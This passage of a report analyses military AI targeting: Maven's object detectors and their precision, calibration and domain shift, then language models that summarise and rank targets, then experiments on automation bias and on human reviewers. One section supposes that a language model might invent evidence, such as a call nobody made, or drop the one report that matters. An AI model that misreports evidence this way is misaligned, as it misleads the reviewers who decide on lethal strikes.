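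Newer programs often do all of this in a neural network, which developers train on labelled examples. The network gives each object a position, a type and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, and the program reports only the objects that score above it. For example, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used a detector to mark vehicles in computer-generated pictures. They kept every detection scoring above 0.35, then checked the pictures and corrected false and missing detections.

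When an automated target recognition (ATR) report reaches an operator, it is a cue to look at something. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone images, and each one appears in a yellow box on the user's screen for a person to validate. CSIS distinguishes Maven's ATR from the Maven Smart System, which displays the ATR's results along with other data. An accuracy figure for the ATR therefore doesn't cover the rest of the platform.

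OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, so it reports 90 launchers and 999 vehicles that are not launchers. Only 90 of its 1,089 reports are right, a precision of 8.3%. Precision is this low, even though both of the detector's error rates seem low, because only one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher.

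Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more launchers. The table shows this trade-off under the simplifying assumption that the scores of launchers and of other vehicles follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
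| Middle | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Very high | 46 | 54 | 10 | 82% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds eight more launchers but adds 3,996 false alarms, or about 500 for each extra launcher. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes about 900 false alarms but misses another 20 launchers. Improving both columns would take a better detector or another source of information, because moving the threshold improves one column and worsens the other. The right setting depends on what a missed launcher might do and on how carefully people check the reports. A commander whose city is under missile attack may reasonably choose a low threshold, as long as nobody treats a yellow box as a confirmed target.

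An accuracy figure can hide all of this. At the middle threshold, the detector labels 98,991 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A program that never reported a launcher would be useless for finding them, but its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%.

The mix of objects in a test also affects precision. If testers used equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%, because it would make 90 correct reports for every false one. It would be no worse at telling launchers from other vehicles on the battlefield, but its reports would be much less likely to be correct there because launchers are rarer.

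### Changed conditions

The arithmetic so far assumes that the detector performs as well in the field as it did in the test. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program whose accuracy fell when its input data changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Simpson did not say how many images the testers used.

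More recent experiments change one condition at a time. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images of the vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. The study also repeated the experiment with parts of every image blacked out. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

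| What the network could see | New images of the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

With the vehicle hidden, the network still correctly identified three vehicles in four in familiar places, because the surroundings differed in some way from one vehicle type to the next. In new places the surroundings caused errors, and the network was more accurate when Shaya hid them. Researchers had warned of this problem in 2004 and 2005 in an older set of radar images of military vehicles, on which networks now score about 99%. Shaya found that a modern network still scored 73.3% on that set with the centre of every image blacked out.

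He also varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. This fits Simpson's account, in which the angle also changed.

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that tested no military system, and most of its results come from one type of network trained on fairly few images. But other recent work also finds that a better network cannot easily make up for changed conditions. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, Remer and colleagues, 2026) compared four network designs on surveillance images and found that the change of conditions mattered more than the choice of design. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detectors and found that their ranking changed on unfamiliar ground,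 and that larger models did not consistently hold up better. An armed force that chooses a detector because it did best on one terrain may therefore not get the best one for another. The advocacy group ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which it says would do badly over Russia or Germany.

Camouflage can make automated target recognition less accurate. Stein and colleagues, mainly at the Dutch research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They scored it by mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well it identifies each vehicle's type and fits a box around the vehicle. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and netting, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered the score more than patterned covers that leave its shape visible.

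The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, and the score recovered to 69.9. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from practice on partly hidden vehicles. The test photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. It would probably do worse on a drone photograph of a vehicle under a net, taken from several kilometres away, because it would also have to find the vehicle.

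Decoys cause false alarms, unlike camouflage, which causes misses. A decoy only has to reproduce the features the software uses, and Shaya's results suggest that these may not be the ones a person would look at. A decoy that looks real on camera may still look wrong on radar or a heat sensor.

### What a confidence score means

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly identify about 90 of every 100 objects it scores at 0.9. Simpson was more worried about his program's calibration than its accuracy. The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence, and nothing in his account suggests that the Air Force had measured 90% accuracy. At that confidence, about ten of every 100 detections should have been wrong, but about 75 were. Raising the score required to accept a detection helps little in that case, because the wrong detections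 also score highly.

A score can also mislead when targets are rarer than they were in the test. Suppose that in a test with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, nine in ten of the objects that score 0.9 are launchers. That score is nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. On a battlefield with 999 other vehicles for each launcher, the screen would still show 0.9 for such an object, but the chance that it is a launcher would be 9 ÷ (9 + 999), or 1 in 112.

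Some programs also have no "none of these" option. Shaya simulated gaps in a reference library by withholding ten of the 40 vehicle types at one viewing angle while supplying the other 30. At the largest gap in angle, the network correctly identified only 9.0% of the withheld vehicles, compared with 22.4% when every type was missing at that angle. It mislabelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It did fairly well on those 30, getting 68.6% right, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a gap. Shaya calls the errors "confident" misidentifications but did not report the network's confidence scores for them.

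### The same mistake many times over

Human analysts make mistakes because they are tired, bored or hurried, or because they see what they expect to see, as the crew of USS Vincennes probably did. An analyst who misreads an image when tired may read it correctly after a rest. Ten analysts will not usually all misread the same vehicle unless they share an expectation, as people who have read the same file often do.

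Software processes the last image of the night the same way as the first, but it also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a detector misclassifies a certain type of water tanker as a launcher when the image is taken from above in low sun. If the region has 300 of these tankers, the software may flag nearly all of them under those conditions. Analysts who each misjudged the tanker 5% of the time would flag about 15, scattered across the region. Repeated errors can also cluster on a map. Forty of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example might be in one water depot, where they could resemble a missile unit.

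Running the program again on the same image won't expose such a mistake, and a different program may make it too. *UAV-DETR* (2026), a paper on detecting small drones, includes a scene in which a whole series of popular detectors and several others of different design labelled the same bird as a drone. Only two detectors got the scene right, including the paper's own. The scene was chosen to show off the new detector, so it can't be used to estimate how common such shared errors are, but it shows that detectors of different designs can make the same one.

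Because the system repeats the same error, developers who learn about the tankers can reduce that error everywhere by adding pictures of them to the training data. Correcting one tired analyst does not improve the next analyst's work.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known comparison of ATR with people uses Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. In tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Maven's training images were mostly of deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Military Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

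The 60% could be the share of objects present that Maven found, or the share of its labels that were right, and the launcher example shows how much the two can differ. Military Times doesn't give the number of images, how long the analysts had or how many false alarms each side produced. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, the conditions of a test are part of any claim about a system's performance, and most of those conditions are missing here.

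The figures are also old. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* reports that Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the number of models had grown a great deal because different models suit different situations. A single percentage would now be an average across many models. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but offers no measurement of its recognition accuracy.

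No official accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. NGA has begun to accredit image models against formal criteria and has approved two, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. To judge what accreditation means for accuracy, outsiders would need to know the standard and the test conditions. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, asks in the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) for sustained investment in test facilities for AI and other technologies, and for better measurement of how usable and tiring such systems are for operators. These are plans for future testing, so the newest public measurements of performance under changed conditions come from researchers who work with public images. Fielded systems may do better or worse.

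Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets there because they are camouflaged. This is an estimate from experience, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher figure.

### What people overlook

A detector that is worse than an analyst can still find targets in images that no analyst would have looked at. CSIS writes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

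Suppose analysts have time to watch a tenth of the footage and find 84% of the objects in it, or 8.4% of all the objects. Software that searches all the footage and finds 60% of the objects will find about seven times as many. In the launcher example, an analyst who examined 1,089 vehicles chosen at random would expect to see one launcher, but the 1,089 vehicles flagged by the detector include 90. Even a list that is 92% wrong can therefore be a good place to start looking. However, the list omits the ten launchers the detector missed, so an analyst who works only from the list will not find them.

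There is some evidence that computer vision helps analysts cover more imagery. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that they sorted through 40% more in a year because of it. This figure measures the volume of images, not how many additional targets were real.

A direct test would count the objects that software finds and analysts miss when both search the same images. The Maven comparison could have supplied this number, but it can't be worked out from the published percentages. If 60% and 84% are both shares of objects found, and if the errors were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.40 × 0.16, or 6.4%, and find 93.6%. If Maven found only objects that the analysts also found, adding it would gain nothing on those images. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since haze and camouflage make objects harder for both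 to find.

### What an object is and how people use it

The software correctly labelled the decommissioned tank in North Carolina as a tank. In a war, though, a tank without a crew, fuel or a working gun may not be worth attacking, and a picture might not reveal its condition. Similarly, a military-type lorry may be carrying flour. A single image often shows an object's type, but the object's legal status depends largely on its use, which depends on who controls it and what they are doing with it.

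The gap is widest for buildings, which can change use without changing shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways the world can come to differ from a program's training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the light is different. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct label changes, as when a barracks becomes a clinic without any visible change to the building. A program that checks only for unfamiliar images will not detect this, because the building looks the same as before.

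The Minab site was an easier case because its appearance had changed, and a classifier trained on schools might even have labelled it a school. But someone would have needed information from outside the image to confirm that children were attending it in February 2026.

### Language models that rank and summarise

A language model's mistakes are harder to check than an image detector's, because the reader must go back to the documents behind the text instead of looking at a picture. CSIS reports that language models in Maven appear mainly to answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. Military Times also says, without naming a source, that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

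A document summary of the kind Albergotti describes can leave out the one report that matters. Suppose a target file contains twelve reports. Eleven, written between 2010 and 2014, describe a barracks, and the twelfth, from 2019, mentions children at the gate. A three-sentence summary that calls the site a barracks fairly reflects most of the file, and each of its statements may have a source. The omission is hard to notice because nothing in the summary refers to the 2019 report.

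A model's summary can also include invented evidence, such as an intercepted call that nobody made, or merge reports on two different buildings as if they described one. A reader can catch invented evidence by checking the original documents, if the summary cites them and the reader has time to open them.

Ranking is harder to score than recognition or summary. A photograph can show whether a vehicle is a launcher, but not whether it should be third or thirtieth on a list. The rank also depends on the detections the model receives. If only 90 of 1,089 detections are right, and 40 of the false ones are tankers in one depot, the model may report a concentration of launchers there. Its report could leave out the individual scores that might have warned an analyst.

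Published figures on these language models mostly concern speed. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. An anonymous NGA official in her book also spoke of a fivefold gain, which may be the same estimate. Neither figure measures what share of the targets were correct.

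No public test appears to measure how often a military AI system omits or invents evidence about a target. The closest public tests concern planning, with the targets given in advance. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that AI tools in an Air Force exercise called DASH-2 produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. A planner can catch some bad plans by checking them against known facts, such as an aircraft's range. To measure omitted or invented evidence, testers would need files in which they already knew every relevant report.

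## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Armed forces rely on human reviewers to catch errors made by targeting software. Reviewers may accept a machine's mistakes too readily (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on a water tanker that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher that the software left unmarked. In military tasks, experimenters have studied errors of commission more than errors of omission, partly because errors of commission are easier to stage.

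### Following wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 people online to play a drone operator. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, eight grey pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, which the participant had to identify from memory. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

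The robot's advice was random. It disagreed with participants half the time, and when it did, they reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were correct, but only 53.8% of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because when a random adviser disagrees with someone who is right 65% of the time, the adviser is wrong in about 65% of those disagreements.

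The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. But nobody told them which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. The online participants rated it more capable than themselves, 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Its appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

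People's doubt about their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answers had been 66% confident in them on average, compared with 49% for those who changed them. The symbols were hard to remember, and people could not check their answers against the pictures because the symbols were no longer there.

In an earlier experiment, participants could usually see the answer for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answers.

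Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This can't be compared directly with Holbrook's much higher figures, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. There were two possible answers and the advice was random, so the adviser disagreed about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants gave way in about 46% of disagreements.

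Most participants were also bad at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following random advice, so changing an answer does not always show misplaced trust. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

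In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had been to university. Their main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

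These percentages understate the harm done by wrong advice, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates still include cases where the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. If first answers were correct as often as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about 10% of the time, and the public about 35% of the time.

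The researchers think that military education and familiarity with AI help explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, though the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

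### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers seem to have counted cadets who were already right, and so had no reason to switch answers, as rejecting the advice. They counted advice as followed only if a participant switched, and their totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (for the cadets, 236 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 gives about 524, and the paper has 516).

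The practice scores allow a rough correction. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. The cadet would already have been right in 77% of those, or 199. That leaves 59 rounds in which the advice could have corrected a mistake, and about 30 of the 229 recorded rejections.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
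| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice (estimate) | about 50% | about 80% |

On these estimates, both groups often refused useful help, but the cadets did so less often. The researchers found no difference in aversion between the groups, so their conclusion may depend on how they counted. They also point out that participants may keep a wrong first answer because they are confident in it, rather than because they distrust AI.

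Serving personnel can be wary of AI too. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

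This is important evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. But the result, as he describes it, concerns how willing officers are to approve proposals, not how well they catch errors. A reviewer who approved 70% of proposals from humans and only 60% from the software could still approve every wrong target the software proposed.

A machine's labels, whether right or wrong, had no significant effect on Australian trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 54 trainees video clips of a person who took out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.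 When the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

The trainees needed some help. For one set of clear clips, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when that person held a camera. Most trainees would have shot the person with the camera, and the researchers suspect that the camera's unusual shape was to blame. A trustworthy label might have prevented some of these mistakes, but only if trainees had used it.

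The second group was so small that the study could have missed a real effect. In one blurred scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant. A related project also found that people may give an AI's information no weight, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

People who reject a machine's advice may cite values as much as accuracy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military moral decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. Such comments help show people's attitudes, but people may not know how much advice has influenced them.

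Overriding a machine when it is right can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, where they say the crew overrode a system that had correctly identified the airliner. The ship's recordings support only a narrower claim, about the aircraft's altitude.

The experiments conflict less once the tasks are compared. Holbrook's participants relied on a machine after the evidence had disappeared, while the Australian trainees could still see the scene and mostly trusted what they saw. But uncertainty can't fully explain the different results, because the Israeli participants also couldn't confirm the claims by looking, and they preferred people to machines. The stakes, the wording of the advice and experience with similar systems may all matter.

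### Objects that the machine did not mark

When software marks one part of an image, the viewer attends less to the rest. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) asked people to find military targets in a simulated landscape using a helmet-mounted or hand-held display. Cues helped participants find the targets they expected but, even when correct, made them more likely to overlook an unexpected target that had no cue.

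Software that marks targets can still help overall, even if it makes analysts worse at finding the targets it misses. Suppose an image set contains 100 launchers, and an analyst working without software would find 84. Software marks 90 of them, and the analyst confirms all 90, then searches for the rest. At the usual rate of 84%, the analyst would find about eight of the remaining ten. If the software's marks are distracting enough to lower that rate to 50%, the analyst would find five. The total would then be 95 instead of 98, still more than the 84 found without software.

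This arithmetic works only when the unmarked objects are of the same kind as the marked ones. Software trained to find launchers will not mark a school bus parked beside one. If the boxes around launchers draw an analyst's attention away from the bus, finding more launchers does not make up for missing it.

The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants always answered before the advice arrived and could not change their answer when none came. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger for commanders, that an AI-assisted process can narrow the options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. The commentary's point is an argument rather than an experimental result, and testing it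 would require comparing people who saw a shortened list with people who saw all the options.

### Rare mistakes

Reviewers who almost never find an error stop looking sooner and become worse at finding one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

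Nobody knows whether reviewers of target lists would miss errors at the same rates. If they did, the results for 1,000 proposed targets would be:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Share missed | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better software would therefore make its reviewers less reliable, but fewer errors would get through overall. The practical danger is that a command would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. If it tested them in an exercise where half of the proposals were wrong, it would conclude that they catch 93% of errors. It would then expect fewer than one wrong approval in the last row, when the true number is three.

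People also made more automation-bias errors with decision aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote. The robot and the aircraft adviser were both wrong half the time, so the experiments with them may be weak evidence of how people would treat a system that had been right for weeks.

Most of the extra misses caused by rarity disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers take back their previous answer. Many of those misses had apparently been hasty responses that the volunteers noticed at once. A cancel button could help with such errors, but it would do much less for an approver who has looked at a plausible record and noticed nothing wrong.

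### Stating how reliable the machine is

People can take a machine's reliability into account only if they know it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated device that identified soldiers by their transponders and, like IFF, could fail to recognise a friend. They varied the device's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately. The crew of USS Gettysburg lacked this kind of information when they took a missing reply as a sign of a missile.

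The aircraft experiments described the adviser in words rather than numbers. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from the well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from the other. Among the young public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full nine-country sample, describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

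Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, meaning that their trust matched what they had been told about the adviser. But the descriptions were false. Both advisers in the experiment were right half the time, so the cadets who trusted the "well-tested" one more gained nothing by it. The same could happen on a battlefield, even with an honest label, if conditions have changed since the tests.

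### Explanations

Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information closed the gap between their approval of human and AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* describes this as reducing aversion and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. Closing the gap does not by itself show that decisions became more accurate. An explanation that makes reviewers more willing to approve good targets may also make them more willing to approve bad ones, unless its details help them tell the two apart.

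Explanations can also misdirect attention. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service who used a machine-learning aid. The researchers argue that an explanation that conflicts with a person's existing beliefs draws attention to the disputed feature and away from other relevant ones. An analyst whose software highlights a vehicle's long tube might similarly spend the available time on the tube and never look at the markings on the door.

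Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. According to the same research, the best designs prompt people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

Some people prefer not to see explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers decided on real loans of $10,000. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when explanations made their decisions more accurate. Lending differs greatly from targeting,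 but these results give reason to doubt that a busy officer will always open an optional explanation, particularly one that might stop a strike the command wants.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the machine's has at least looked at the evidence. Holbrook and both teams using the aircraft task required this step, but many participants still changed correct answers after seeing the machine's advice, so it is not enough on its own. It is unclear how much the step helped, because none of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

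Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice with those who saw the advice from the start. The 19 participants were veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first may therefore reduce automation bias but increase aversion to the AI's advice, a trade-off that is worthwhile if the machine is often wrong but not if it is usually better than the person.

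Holbrook and colleagues suggest two variants. One imposes a pause before the advice appears, and the other shows the advice only on request. The researchers cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. No comparable result has been published for either variant in targeting.

### Training on failures

People who have seen a machine fail check it more carefully. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 participants to run a simulated technical process with a program that diagnosed faults. The program gave half of them some wrong diagnoses during training, and this group later examined more of the information needed to verify its advice than the other half did. The researchers warned that such training might not completely remove the risk of people checking too little.

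Training can help people catch rare errors too. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to get searchers to adopt a better standard had failed, but short retraining sessions worked. Targets were common in those sessions, and searchers learned at once whether each answer was right. They kept a better standard when targets became rare again. The equivalent for a targeting staff would be regular practice on files with known errors, but no published trial seems to have tested that.

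General knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. A short introductory course might therefore move staff from suspicion to overconfidence. But among people who had done badly when practising the task, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. The survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

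### Allowing more time

The experiments give only partial support to the idea that people catch more errors when they have longer to look. In the harder aircraft rounds, participants changed their answers three to four percentage points more often. These rounds allowed as little as seven seconds, but they also hid more of the aircraft, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to the shorter time.

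Holbrook's participants could study the final picture for as long as they liked, but they still abandoned correct answers. More time helped them little because the picture no longer contained the symbol they were trying to remember. For the same reason, a reviewer gains little from spending an extra hour rereading an out-of-date file.

### A person and a machine together

In Holbrook's laboratory, people alone were right 72.1% of the time and the robot 50%. The robot agreed with participants half the time, and they then almost always kept their answers, so their accuracy stayed at about 72.1%. When it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Across both cases, participants were right about 63% of the time after hearing from the robot, which is worse than they did alone.

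*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because they were also better at judging when to follow it. Adding a human reviewer to a highly accurate system may lower its accuracy on routine cases, but the reviewer may still catch an error that the system could never detect. An average across tasks can't show which effect is larger for a particular kind of target.

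People learn when to trust a machine partly by finding out whether its answers or their own were correct. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which participants sorted factory products with a machine's help and saw the true answer after each decision. People in such studies trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Targeting staff rarely get such prompt feedback. Four months after Minab, the detailed damage assessment that might have provided feedback had not begun.

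### From the laboratory to the command post

None of these experiments reproduces a command post. According to the robot study, its task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The West Point cadets and Australian trainees will become officers, but few had experience of real operations. The Israeli experiments come closest in participants and equipment. Published tests in which drone crews or targeting analysts face known machine errors are hard to find.

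Command-post staff have some advantages over someone with seven seconds to classify an aircraft. They have more training and more time, although reports of very short reviews in Gaza suggest that they do not always have much time. They can consult a lawyer, an imagery specialist or another sensor, and they know that a wrong answer may kill people. But they may also be tired, under fire or behind schedule, and a proposal may reach them with the apparent approval of several colleagues.

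Organisations can also create overreliance that tests of individuals would not detect. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to three deaths, at a time when established practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. A sceptical operator may have little freedom to act on their doubts.

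The direction of the results is therefore more useful than the percentages. Reviewers will probably defer to the machine more often when they are unsure, cues will probably draw their attention, and they will probably miss more of the errors they rarely see. But the results don't justify predicting that officers will reverse 58% of their correct judgements or follow wrong advice only 8% of the time.

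The most important difference may be what evidence people have for checking the AI. In the easier aircraft rounds, a participant who doubted the AI could look at the wings and tail again and find that it was wrong, whereas a reviewer who doubts a proposal based on an old target record may have only that record to check.

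## What approval can catch when targets are many and sources are shared

On a long target list, the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve depends on three quantities:

errors that pass = targets × error rate × (1 − share caught)

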